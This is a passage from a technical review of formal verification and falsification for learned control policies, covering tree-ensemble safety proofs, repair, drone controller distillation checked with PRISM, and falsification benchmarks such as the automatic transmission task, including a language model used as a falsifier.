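The search starts with the set of all start states. In each round it checks for unsafe states, removes goal states, groups the rest by the action the policy picks, and computes all possible next states. If the set stops changing, the policy is safe for runs of any length. The sets are exact, so there are no spurious paths, but the method requires integer variables and does not apply to Turtlebot.

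The difficult part is finding the states in which the ensemble picks each action. Schubert and Höller tried doing this for the whole state space in advance, using shortcuts to avoid many combinations of leaves. In one of their examples, an action leads by 13 points with two trees left to evaluate. The other action can gain at most 7 points in one tree and 5 in the other, so those trees cannot change the result. Their incremental version instead computes the policy's choices in each round only for the states the search has just reached.

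They ran both this version and Jain and colleagues' method on 30 ensembles, without the applicability filter and under the same limits of 12 hours and 4 GB. "Failed" means that a run exceeded one of these limits:

| Ensembles | Trees | Depth limit | Predicate abstraction | Incremental diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 4 blocks (ten) | 5–20 | 4–8 | 2–7 s | 2–4 s |
| 6 blocks, without costs (two) | 5–20 | 8–15 | 19–58 s | 8 s |
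| 6 blocks, with costs, forest | 10 | 10 | 2,118 s | 12 s |
| 6 blocks, with costs, boosted | 20 | 8 | 3,153 s | 138 s |
| 8 blocks, without costs, forest | 30 | 15 | Failed | Failed |
| 8 blocks, without costs, boosted | 30 | 8 | 12,140 s | 1,459 s |
| 8 blocks, with costs, forest | 5 | 6 | Failed | 10 s |
| 8 blocks, with costs, boosted | 20 | 8 | Failed | Failed |
| Transport, forest | 20 | 15 | Failed | Failed |
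| Transport, boosted | 10 | 4 | 1,075 s | 2 s |
| Transport with package count (four) | 5–10 | 4–8 | 8–12 s | 5–8 s |
| Beluga (six) | 5–30 | 4–6 | 5–26 s | 0–4 s |

The incremental version settled 27 cases and predicate abstraction settled 26, so the incremental version's main advantage is speed. Computing the policy's choices in advance settled two more cases, the forests for Transport and for eight blocks without costs. The fastest runs took about one hour and 1.2 hours, respectively. Only the boosted ensemble for eight blocks with costs remains open, though Schubert and Höller showed that it has no unsafe path of 28 steps or fewer.

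All the settled ensembles are safe except the boosted one for Transport, which also took longer to verify than its teacher. But "safe" here means only that the policy never reaches an unsafe state before the goal, so a policy that never reaches the goal can still be safe. In five of the six Beluga cases, the search ended after one step, too few to deliver several parts. Without the applicability filter, these policies probably chose an impossible action at the start and got stuck. If so, the proofs are correct but of little practical interest.

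### Repairing an ensemble

Some of the same researchers later worked on repairing unsafe ensembles. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues search simulated runs for failures and trace each one back to the decision that made it possible. They then change the leaf scores as little as possible so that the ensemble picks a different action there. In the robot example, lowering tree B's score for "forward" from 2 to 0.9 would keep the robot at distance 1. Unlike VESPA, this method requires no further training.

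Changing a leaf also affects the other states that share it, which turned out to be an advantage. On Beluga with five parts, the original policy could fail from every start state. Penalty trees that blocked only the faulty decisions the search had found did not reduce the share of start states from which the policy could fail. Changing the leaves reduced that share to zero and raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 69% to 100%.

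The repair was less successful on Blocksworld with eight blocks and costs. Before the repair, failures were possible from 1.3% of the start states. The repair eliminated these failures, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 92% to 37% because the policy began to cycle.

Cascioli and colleagues proved that the repaired policy was safe on six of the 21 problems in their main results. On most of the others, the verifier ran out of time or memory. It ran out of memory on all three tasks with continuous variables: a bouncing ball, an inverted pendulum and a car that follows another. After the repair, they found no failures in any of these three tasks from 10,000 new start states.

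## From neural drone controllers to trees and a probabilistic model checker

The proofs so far gave yes-or-no results for a single controller. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) calculated probabilities for a whole team of drones, such as the chance that any two collide. They distilled the drones' neural controllers into trees, analysed the trees, and argued that the safety results carry over to the neural controllers.

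### The drones and their trees

Three, five or seven simulated drones move on a 20-by-20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell up, down, left or right, and sends one of 128 message codes to every drone within eight cells. Most of the results are for five drones.

Each drone observes 14 numbers, including its position and velocity. Trees trained on these numbers alone picked the teacher's action in 78.2% of held-out states, a measure called fidelity. Raw coordinates don't suit a tree that tests one variable at a time, because whether another drone is too close depends on the horizontal and vertical distances together.

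Farooq and Iqbal therefore designed 50 features by hand. The 15 spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised fidelity to 89.4%. Adding 20 features about messages raised it to 94.7%, and adding 15 about the progress of the task raised it to 97.9%. Farooq and Iqbal used CART to fit the trees to 100,000 of the teachers' decisions. Each tree has about 1,800 tests.

### Translating a tree into PRISM

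PRISM is a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates how likely an event is in a system with finitely many states. As *COOL-MC* (2026) explains, a PRISM model consists of commands, each with a condition on the current state and a list of possible updates with their probabilities.

The trees' tests become conditions on whole numbers. For example, "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12", because squared distances on a grid are whole numbers and 3.5² is 12.25.

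The probabilities come from the trees' errors. If a leaf's action matched the teacher's in 94% of the held-out states that reached the leaf, the model executes that action with probability 0.94 and each of the other four actions with probability 0.015. The start positions are also random, while the rules of the grid are fixed.

PRISM can then work backwards from the end of the episode. Let pₖ(s) be the probability of a collision within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already a collision, and otherwise

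pₖ(s) = Σ P(s → s′) · pₖ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Suppose a drone has a 1.5% chance of moving into its neighbour now, and a 0.1% chance of a later collision if it doesn't. The total is 0.015 + 0.985 × 0.001, or about 1.6%. Unlike a simulation, the calculation includes every start position and every random branch of the model, however rare.

### Adding up the pairs

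A model of all five drones together would have far too many states. Farooq and Iqbal instead analysed two drones at a time, with about 160,000 reachable states per pair, and added up the results:

P(any collision) ≤ sum of P(i and j collide) over all pairs

This inequality, called the union bound, always holds, even if collisions tend to happen together. Five drones form 10 pairs and seven form 21. The whole analysis took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

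Each drone in a pair also reacts to the positions and messages of drones outside the pair, so a model of the pair has to include those drones too. Farooq and Iqbal replaced them with random processes fitted to 1,000 recorded runs. These processes depend only on a drone's rough location, its number of neighbours and a distance class. The median situation had 87 samples. If a drone takes an action 1% of the time in such a situation, that action will be missing from the 87 samples about four times in ten.

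For three drones, the whole team could also be analysed at once, which gave a collision probability of 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from the union bound. For seven drones, the union bound gave 0.41%.

They then estimated how much fitting errors could add. Halving the number of recorded runs had changed the collision estimate by 0.08 percentage points. They treated this as the largest possible error for one pair and multiplied it by 21 pairs to get 1.68 points. That alone exceeds the 1% limit, and adding the estimate of 0.41% gives about 2.1%, although they describe the total as well below the limit. The same calculation for five drones gives 0.3% plus 0.8 points, or 1.1%, which also exceeds the limit.

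This sum may be too pessimistic. The 0.08 points seem to be the change for the whole team, since no single pair had a collision probability above 0.042%. Multiplying them by 21 would then count the same error many times. However, one test with half the data is not enough to determine how large the error might be, so without the multiplication there is no worst-case bound.

### The eighteen properties

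Farooq and Iqbal checked five safety properties, six about completing the task and seven about cooperation. They report that 16 of the 18 hold for five drones. To compare the trees with their teachers, they also ran the neural controllers for 10,000 simulated episodes:

| Property | Required | Tree model | Neural controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
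| A drone violates the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep a minimum distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team gets stuck | At most 2% | 0.8% | – |
| The team always stays in contact | At least 90% | 94.3% | – |
| The team captures at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all targets in 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
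| Drones take on different roles | At least 75% | 68.8% | – |

The neural controllers did slightly better than the tree model on all six properties compared. Farooq and Iqbal write that the safety differences lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but every difference in their table is larger than its interval. For collisions, the difference is 0.1 points and the interval is ±0.09. The safety differences are therefore small but probably real, and in these cases the tree model underestimates the neural controllers' safety.

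The count of 16 is less informative than it looks. Any controller meets the requirement that every episode ends, because the simulation stops after 200 steps. Another property requires the statement "if a drone has found a target, the team learns of it" to be true at some moment. As printed, this property is already satisfied at the start of a run, because no drone has found a target yet.

The results reported for two other properties contradict each other. One property requires the team to capture at least three targets in 70% of runs, and the other requires it to capture all targets within 200 steps in 50% of runs. With three targets and 200-step episodes, both describe the same event. Yet the paper counts the 70% requirement as met and reports only 43.8% for the other. The controllers' stated task success rate of 73.8% is consistent with the first result but not the second.

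The 97% minimum-distance result is also hard to reconcile with the start positions, which the paper describes as uniformly random. With a minimum distance of two cells, the paper's example, five drones starting in random, distinct cells would include an adjacent pair, counting diagonals, in about one run in six. At most about 83% of runs could then keep the distance from the first step. Either the drones start further apart than described, or the 97% refers to a single pair. The start positions matter because the results apply only to the start distribution in the model, and Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that clustered starts could be less safe.

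### What is proved and what is estimated

PRISM's calculation is a proof about a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. How much it says about the drones depends on how the chain was built:

| Part of the model | Basis |
|---|---|
| Movement, collisions and captures | Exact rules of the simulated grid |
| The trees' tests | Exact translation, except for a lookup table that approximates how drones weigh messages |
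| Total over all pairs | Proved, if the probabilities for the pairs are correct |
| How often a leaf's action is wrong | Estimated from 20,000 held-out states |
| Behaviour of the other drones | Fitted to 1,000 recorded runs |

Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their treatment of leaf errors is conservative. The model draws each error at random, whereas real errors may be systematic. If a leaf is wrong mainly when another drone blocks the way, its average error rate understates the danger. Removing the random errors lowered the collision estimate only from 0.3% to 0.25%, but this comparison doesn't test whether real errors occur when they are most dangerous.

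They suggest replacing each estimated probability with a confidence interval and having PRISM use the worst value in every interval. They expect this to raise the collision bound from 0.3% to about 0.8%, still below the limit. The new bound would be more cautious, but it would depend on the intervals containing the true values.

### From the tree to its teacher

Farooq and Iqbal also state a bound that links the two policies. Suppose the tree and its teacher start in the same state. Their runs are identical until they first disagree. If ε is the share of decisions on which they disagree and H is the number of steps, the probability that they ever disagree is at most H·ε. In the worst case, every disagreement leads to a collision, so

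P(teacher collides) ≤ P(tree collides) + H·ε

With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the second term is 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information, as Farooq and Iqbal point out. To keep the total below 1%, the tree could disagree with its teacher only about once in 28,600 decisions. That limit is for one drone, and a team of five makes five times as many decisions.

Even at 97.9% fidelity, disagreements add up over a run. If they were independent from step to step, the two policies would agree throughout a 200-step run with probability 0.979²⁰⁰, or about 1.4%.

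Independence is unrealistic, however, because consecutive states are similar, so a tree that disagrees with its teacher at one step is likely to disagree at the next. Each drone averages 4.2 disagreements per full run. Fidelity alone does not show whether these all fall in 2.1% of the runs, with the policies agreeing at every step of the other 97.9%, or are spread evenly, so that no run is free of disagreement.

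A disagreement between the tree and its teacher isn't necessarily dangerous, because a drone can often pass an obstacle on either side. Farooq and Iqbal found that only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells. This is reassuring only if such close encounters are common. If they make up 1% of all states, the tree disagrees with its teacher in about 15% of them.

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, show that a decision tree can imitate its neural teacher imperfectly and still outperform it. The test states all had at least one heavily loaded power line, and the tree chose the same action as the teacher in only 78.3% of them. Yet it kept a simulated grid running through 59 of 100 three-week episodes, compared with 37 for the teacher. One reason may be that the teacher sometimes picked actions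 at random, while the tree always picked the same action in the same state. In one episode that the tree completed, though, the load on a line briefly exceeded 120% of its limit.

Small differences between a tree and its teacher can also cause failures. In toy Pong, the tree lost from a start state that its teacher handled correctly. A proof about a tree therefore guarantees nothing about its teacher without a useful bound on how much the two differ.

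For the drones, simulating the neural controllers directly gives the best evidence about them. About 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes is enough to conclude, without the tree, that the collision rate is below 1% for those start positions. The tree is more useful for checking rare branches or new start positions, but those results describe the tree rather than the neural controllers.

### Using the tree instead of the network

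The simplest solution is to use the tree as the drone's controller. The model then no longer needs random leaf errors, because the tree's action is correct by definition. The model of the other drones would still need fitting, but to runs in which trees control the whole team.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 leaves performed about as well as their teachers on most tasks. The trees' returns were much lower on two harder tasks, which involved the simulated walking and running robots Walker2D and HalfCheetah.

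Training the tree directly avoids the need for a teacher. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, which König and colleagues used for VESPA's trees. Gradient training requires that small changes in the parameters cause small changes in the output, but a threshold test jumps from one branch to the other. SYMPOL uses the hard tests when it picks actions and treats them as smooth only when it calculates how to adjust the parameters. The policy it trains is therefore the same tree that the engineer later verifies and deploys.

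Marton and colleagues compared these trees with neural networks and with trees distilled from them, with up to eight levels of tests. Higher returns are better:

| Task | SYMPOL tree | Distilled tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Mountain-car, continuous | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

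Direct training helped most on Pendulum and Lunar Lander, where distillation lost the most performance. But on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, even the SYMPOL tree performed far worse than the network. The trees were also small, averaging about 50 nodes.

A small tree can reveal faults before anyone attempts a proof. In a grid world where the goal was always in the same corner, Marton and colleagues could see from the tree that the agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava rather than look for the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Training with random positions fixed this.

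### Proofs about the network itself

If a model has finitely many states, distillation may be unnecessary. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes a tool, COOL-MC, that starts in the initial state, looks up the policy's action, adds the possible next states to the model, and repeats this for each of those states. The policy can be a neural network, and the result applies to that network without distillation error. Farooq and Iqbal chose trees because they regard such tools as limited to single agents and unable to handle drones that make their own decisions and exchange messages.

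Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, took another route and converted the network into a tree that picks the same action in every state. Their method works for networks of ReLU units and has three steps:

1. Split the states according to whether a unit's input is positive, and repeat this for every unit. Within each resulting region, the network's scores are linear functions of the state.
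2. Split each region further wherever two actions have equal scores.
3. Create a leaf as soon as one action has the highest score throughout a region.

In one example, a network has one hidden unit, which outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The network scores its three actions as 0.001, 0 and the unit's output. The equivalent tree first tests whether x ≤ 0 and, if so, picks the first action. Otherwise it tests whether x ≤ 0.001, and picks the first action if so and the third if not.

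Anything proved about this tree also holds for the network. But most of the tree's tests combine several variables, so its leaf regions have sloping sides, unlike the convenient boxes of an ordinary tree.

The tree can also grow exponentially with the number of units in the network. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023), a similar conversion turns a network with n units into a tree of depth n, which could have 2ⁿ leaves. Lee and Jaakkola proved that a suitable network with M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves (*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, 2019).

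Chang and colleagues avoid much of this growth by leaving out branches that no state can reach. Their bound on the tree's size is polynomial in the width of the network's layers, but the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers, so the bound grows quickly with the number of inputs. A single layer of 20 units divides the state space into at most 211 regions with two inputs and 6,196 with four. With 14 inputs, the number each drone observes, the maximum is over a million.

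They converted each of their mountain-car and cart-pole networks in less than a minute. The largest had two hidden layers of 32 units for mountain-car and two of eight for cart-pole. Verifying the trees was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the networks on mountain-car, and up to twice as fast on cart-pole. They achieved these speedups by tracking reachable sets step by step. When they encoded the whole cart-pole run as one formula, the solver could not get beyond ten steps within 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours), even with the trees. Exact conversion produces a tree that behaves identically to its teacher network, but the tree is still hard to verify.

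### Bounding the difference

The remaining option is to accept an inexact copy and measure its error. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) presents such a method for environments whose equations are unknown. The method uses sampled runs to learn a finite model of the environment and a distilled policy that acts on the model's states. In the improved version, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), the cart-pole model has 512 states. A verifier can check the distilled policy because the model is finite, even though the policy isn't a tree.

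The bound on the average difference in behaviour between the real environment and the model is

average difference ≤ (L_R + γ·L_P) / (1 − γ)

L_R is the model's average error in predicting the reward, L_P is its average error in predicting the next state, and γ is the discount factor. The difference limits how far the two can diverge in an event's discounted probability, which gives later events less weight.

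For cart-pole, Delgrange and colleagues report a discounted failure probability of about 3% in the finite model. They measured error limits of 0.005 for L_R and 0.4 for L_P, with γ = 0.99. These values give a bound of about 40, which is useless for a probability because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even without the reward error, L_P would have to be about 4,000 times smaller to guarantee that the probability is correct to within one percentage point.

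A better model would make the bound useful for the distilled policy but not for the teacher, because the bound compares the distilled policy's behavior in the real environment with its behavior in the model. The bound also covers only the average error, so a few states could have much larger errors.

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, do obtain a guarantee for the teacher, but a statistical one. Their teachers are networks that control a pendulum, a mountain car or a cart-pole from camera images, which are too complex for existing verifiers. Their students are small networks that receive the physical state directly. The method has four steps:

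1. Divide the start states into regions, and compute the student's reachable set for each.
2. Run teacher and student from the same 60 random start states in a region, and record the largest distance between the two runs each time.
3. Take the third-largest of the 60 distances. A new random run will stay within it with a probability of at least 95%.
4. Widen the student's reachable set by this distance, and check whether it still lies inside the goal.

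With several students per task, each trained for a different part of the start set, this method verified 72% to 79% of the regions that were safe in simulation. Applying the same statistics to the teacher alone verified only 47% to 67%, so the students provided useful information about the teacher here. Each task took about six hours.

However, the guarantee covers a random start state, not every start state, and allows the teacher to stray further in up to 5% of cases. A higher confidence level would require more runs, and no finite number of runs would rule out failures as rare as those of König and colleagues' cart-pole tree, which failed from 12 of 100 million start states.

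## Searching a black-box simulator for a failing run: the automatic transmission benchmark

Proofs about whole runs need a model of the environment that a verifier can use, whereas falsification needs only a simulator. The controller being tested by falsification can be a tree, a neural network of any size or conventional software.

Researchers often compare search methods on a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The inputs are the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325) over time, and the outputs are the car's speed, its engine speed and the selected gear. The car starts at rest. One requirement, AT1, is that the speed never exceeds 120 in the first 20 seconds. The task is to find throttle and brake inputs that violate this requirement. A car that exceeds 120 is not faulty, but the benchmark is useful because counterexamples are known to exist, so a search that finds none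 has missed them.

### Scoring a run

The robustness score measures how far a run is from violating its specification. For AT1 it is

score = min (120 − speed(t)) over all times t from 0 to 20 seconds

A run whose speed peaks at 114 scores 6. A run that peaked at 121.5 would score −1.5, and a negative score means the run is a counterexample. A pass-or-fail test would give the same result for peaks of 60 and 119, although the second run comes much closer to failing. Unlike local robustness, the score describes a whole run.

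Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements about signals over time. Each part of an STL formula has its own score, and a few rules combine them:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120 | 120 − speed |
| not A | Minus the score of A |
| A and B | The smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | The larger of the two scores |
| Always A, within a time interval | The smallest score of A in the interval |
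| Eventually A, within a time interval | The largest score of A in the interval |

"If A, then B" means "not A, or B". AT6a, for example, requires that if the engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 35 for the first four seconds. Suppose the engine speed peaks at 2,900 and the car reaches 33 in the first four seconds. "Not A" scores −100 and B scores 2, so the run gets the larger score, 2. If the engine speed peaks at 4,500 instead, the score for "not A" rises to 1,500, so the run scores 1,500.

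The second run satisfies the requirement only because the condition about the engine doesn't hold. Its score also contains no information about the car's speed, because the much larger engine numbers determine the result. This is called the scale problem, and some search tools avoid it by evaluating the parts of a formula separately.

### Reducing a signal to ten numbers

The throttle can change at any moment, so there are infinitely many possible input signals. Search tools usually choose the input's values at a few evenly spaced control points and interpolate between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, spread over a 50-second simulation, so each input is a list of ten numbers.

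They compare two inputs, both without braking. In one, the throttle is fully open at the first three control points and closed at the other four. The throttle starts to close after about 17 seconds, and the speed peaks at 119.6 within the time window, for a score of 0.42. In the other, the throttle stays fully open throughout. The speed reaches 120.2 and the score is −0.21, so this input is a counterexample.

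A search starts from ordinary driving and tries to reach such an input. It might begin with a half-open throttle and a peak speed of 90, which scores 30. If more throttle lowers the score to 6 and less braking lowers it to 0.42, both changes brought the search closer to a failure, even though no run has failed yet. The search stops at the first negative score.

Fewer control points make the search easier but restrict what it can find. With three brake points in 50 seconds, no input can represent a driver who taps the brake every second, so the search can never find a failure that requires such braking.

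### Random sampling and simulated annealing

The simplest method picks each control point at random and ignores earlier scores. It works well when failures are common. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results of an annual competition for falsification tools. Each tool gets ten attempts per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Random sampling took 7.6 simulations on average to violate the requirement that the engine speed stay below 4,750 for ten seconds. On AT1, it found no violation in any of its ten attempts.

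A rough calculation shows why. Only the first four throttle points and the first two brake points have much effect on the first 20 seconds. Even if a run failed whenever all six values were in the most favourable tenth of their ranges, only one random input in a million would fail. The real fraction is probably smaller, since even a fully open throttle exceeds the limit by only 0.2.

Simulated annealing uses the scores. It makes a small random change to the current input and keeps the change if the score falls. If the score rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability

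exp(−Δ / T)

where T, the "temperature", gradually falls. A change that raises the score by 2 has a 37% chance of acceptance at T = 2 but only a 2% chance at T = 0.5. Early in the search, this helps it escape from an input that is better than all its neighbours but still doesn't violate the requirement. Later, the search settles into the best region it has found.

Simulated annealing can still get stuck. In *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026) used it on simulations of a bicycle, a kite, a quadcopter and an F-16 fighter jet. They deliberately chose requirements for which it found a violation in 55% to 90% of searches. The remaining searches missed a failure that others had found.

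### Bayesian optimisation

Simulated annealing compares each new score only with the current one and forgets the rest. Bayesian optimisation uses all of them to build a surrogate, a cheap approximation that predicts the score of inputs nobody has simulated yet. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. For each input w, it gives a predicted score m(w) and a standard deviation s(w), which is small near inputs already simulated and large far from them. The next input to simulate is the one with the lowest value of

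m(w) − √β · s(w)

where β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose √β is 2, one input has a predicted score of 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has a predicted score of 7 with a standard deviation of 4. The values are 2 and −1, so the method simulates the second input, which has the worse prediction but could plausibly turn out to be negative. The result then improves the surrogate.

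A standard Gaussian process models the score as a smooth function of the input. But the "and" and "or" rules of STL take the smaller or larger of two scores, which creates kinks wherever the two cross. In *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) therefore fit a separate Gaussian process to each basic condition. They calculate the cautious value above for each one and combine these values using the formula's minimum and maximum operations.

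They first tried this on a problem with a single parameter w between 0 and 10, where the score is the larger of sin w + 0.65 and cos w + 0.65. The score is negative only between about 3.85 and 4.00, or 1.6% of the range. With two surrogates, the search settled on the minimum within about five steps in all 15 trials. With one surrogate for the combined score, it took more than 35 steps, and in five of the trials it never found the minimum.

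They then searched for failures of three simulated machines:

- **A braking car** approaches an obstacle five metres away at 3 metres per second. Its sensor can report any distance between 4.5 and 5.5 metres at each of 100 time steps, so the search has 100 parameters. The controller is a simple linear formula.
- **Reacher**, a robot arm trained by reinforcement learning, must reach a target or at least avoid unnecessary rotation. The six parameters are the target's position and small disturbances to the arm's position and velocity.
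- **Mountain-car** has five parameters: start position, start velocity, goal position, maximum speed and engine power. The car must reach the goal quickly, or else stay near its start and within a speed limit. Ghosh and colleagues tested two controllers, trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms.

The table shows the worst score found, averaged over ten searches. Lower scores mean more serious violations:

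| System | Simulations per search | Separate surrogates | Single surrogate | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 250 | −0.0138 | – | −0.0067 |
| Reacher | 200 | −0.1283 | −0.1212 | – |
| Mountain-car, first controller | 200 | −0.5435 | −0.3902 | −0.0438 |

The braking car has only one condition, so it needs only one surrogate. On the other two tasks, separate surrogates also found more counterexamples than the alternatives. Random sampling found none in some Reacher searches. On mountain-car with the first controller, the single surrogate found fewer counterexamples than random sampling, because it modelled the score so badly that it directed the search to the wrong inputs.

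The mountain-car failures may not be the controller's fault. The search could reduce the engine's power to a third of the midpoint of its range, and perhaps no controller could reach the goal quickly with such a weak engine. Before blaming a controller for a counterexample, one should check that another controller could have passed the same test.

### Why surrogates weaken as parameters multiply

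A Gaussian process predicts well only near inputs that have already been simulated. If each parameter has ten levels, 100 simulations cover every combination of two parameters, but ten parameters have ten billion combinations, and 1,500 simulations leave almost all of them far from any known score. There, the Gaussian process predicts little more than its starting guess, with a large uncertainty, so it gives little guidance on where to search.

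However, Bayesian optimisation beat random sampling on the braking car despite its 100 parameters, so the number of parameters is not the only thing that matters. Ghosh and colleagues also tried compressing these into fewer parameters, but the more they compressed, the worse the results got. The task may be easier than its parameter count suggests, because every sensor reading that overstates the distance has a similar effect, making the car brake later.

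Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, avoid the problem by modelling the machine instead of the score. A single simulation yields one score but thousands of examples of how the state changes from one moment to the next. Their method has five steps:

1. Simulate the system with a random input and record the run.
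2. Train a small neural network to predict how fast the state changes, given the current state and input.
3. Find a short formula that closely matches the network.
4. Use the formula to calculate an input signal with the lowest possible score. This requires replacing each minimum and maximum with a smooth approximation.
5. Simulate the real system with this input. If the score is negative, stop. Otherwise add the run to the data and return to step 2.

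The last step is necessary because the formula is only an approximation, so its counterexamples may be spurious. Checking a counterexample takes just one more simulation, unlike in verification. In one successful case, the optimiser's predicted score was −2.13 and the real system's score was −2.01.

Kötz and colleagues tested the method on a magnet that a neural network holds in the air at a changing target height. They ran ten searches for each of three requirements, with up to ten experiments per search. All the searches succeeded on the first two requirements, after an average of 3.0 experiments for the first and 2.4 for the second. Six succeeded on the third, after an average of 4.8. In an earlier competition, random sampling had needed 38.6 simulations on the first requirement.

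Part of this advantage probably comes from looser input restrictions. The 2026 competition rules require at least three seconds between jumps in the target height, or exactly three constant segments. Kötz and colleagues let the optimiser change the target at every time step, and the target changes rapidly in the counterexamples for the first two requirements. Those requirements give the magnet two seconds to settle near its target, which is hard for any controller if the target keeps moving. The method also does not yet apply to systems that switch between modes, such as a car changing gear.

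### Asking a language model

A person would break AT1 without optimisation by pressing the accelerator to the floor. A numerical search cannot do this because it receives ten unnamed numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues therefore used a large language model for the search. Their prompt contains the STL formula, the name and range of each input, and the ten most recent attempts with their scores. It also lists the speed at several moments of each run, and the time and speed when the run came closest to a violation. The model returns one new input, the simulator runs it, and the result is added to the next prompt.

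The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which broke AT1 with its first input in all ten searches. It did the same for five other requirements. The smaller GPT-5 nano did much better when the prompt included the names and the formula. With them, it always broke AT1, after an average of 1.4 simulations. With only numbered inputs and scores, it needed an average of 25.2 simulations and failed in one of ten searches.

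The method matched or beat the best tool from the 2025 competition on 14 of 21 requirements. It found no failing run for four, including two about gears. One of these, AT51, requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. A gear is either selected or not, so the score is constant over large ranges of inputs and can't guide the model's search. On one requirement for the levitating magnet, the language model succeeded in one of ten searches, while random sampling succeeded in all ten. Part of the reason may be that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues stopped each search after 100 simulations to limit costs, compared with 1,500 in the competition.

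A search that uses fewer simulations can still take longer. On the car, GPT-5 mini found a run that violated AT6a after 3.3 simulations, against 74.4 for random sampling, but each step with GPT-5 mini took an average of 82 seconds. If each simulation took one second, random sampling would finish in just over a minute and GPT-5 mini in about four and a half minutes. The language model is therefore more attractive when the simulator is slow.

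The benchmark also dates from 2015, so the model may have seen descriptions of it or even solutions to it during training. The experiment with the names does not rule this out, because the names would help the model recognise the benchmark as well as reason about it. The simple reasoning is enough for AT1, but a test on unpublished systems would show how well the method works when the answer is less obvious.

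### The 2026 competition

The AT1 results vary widely. The table includes the competition entries for which the 2026 report gives an AT1 result, and the language model for comparison:

| Tool | Method | Successful searches | Average simulations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Independent random inputs | 0 of 10 | – |
| ARIsTEO | Search on a fast approximate model | 0 of 10 | – |
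| ATheNA | Simulated annealing with hints from engineers | 0 of 10 | – |
| ConBO-LS | Bayesian optimisation | 0 of 10 | – |
| ForeSee | Tree search over the parts of the formula | 8 of 10 | 472.6 |
| FalCAuN | Model checking of a learned finite model | 10 of 10 | 448.0 |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 of 10 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 mini (outside the competition) | Language model | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |

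ATheNA failed even though its hint for AT1 is to keep the throttle high and the brake low. The hint covers the throttle for only the first 17 seconds, and in the near miss above, the throttle started to close at about that time. FalCAuN has the advantage of choosing from only a few input values. Its throttle can be 0, 50 or 100 and its brake is either off or fully on, so the extreme inputs that violate AT1 are always among its options.

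The comparison is somewhat uneven. CRLFal used a fixed input format that held the throttle and brake constant for at least five seconds at a time. ConBO-LS had to share its 1,500 simulations among all ten requirements for the car. FReaK did not enter in 2026, though it had the best result on 20 of the 21 requirements in Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' comparison with the 2025 tools. It had found a violation of AT1 in all ten searches, after an average of 4.8 simulations.

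No method is best on every requirement. On AT51, where the language model found no failing run, CRLFal succeeded in all ten searches, with an average of 40.7 simulations. CRLFal trains a neural network to choose each input based on the system's current output. It rewards the network at every step for behaviour that contributes to a violation, which provides more feedback than a single score at the end of the run.

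The organisers also replay the reported inputs to check that they break the requirement. Some of FalCAuN's counterexamples failed this check because the tool evaluates signals only at separate moments and can miss what happens in between. Schilling and colleagues' continuous-time method was designed to avoid this weakness.

### Training a ship on its failures

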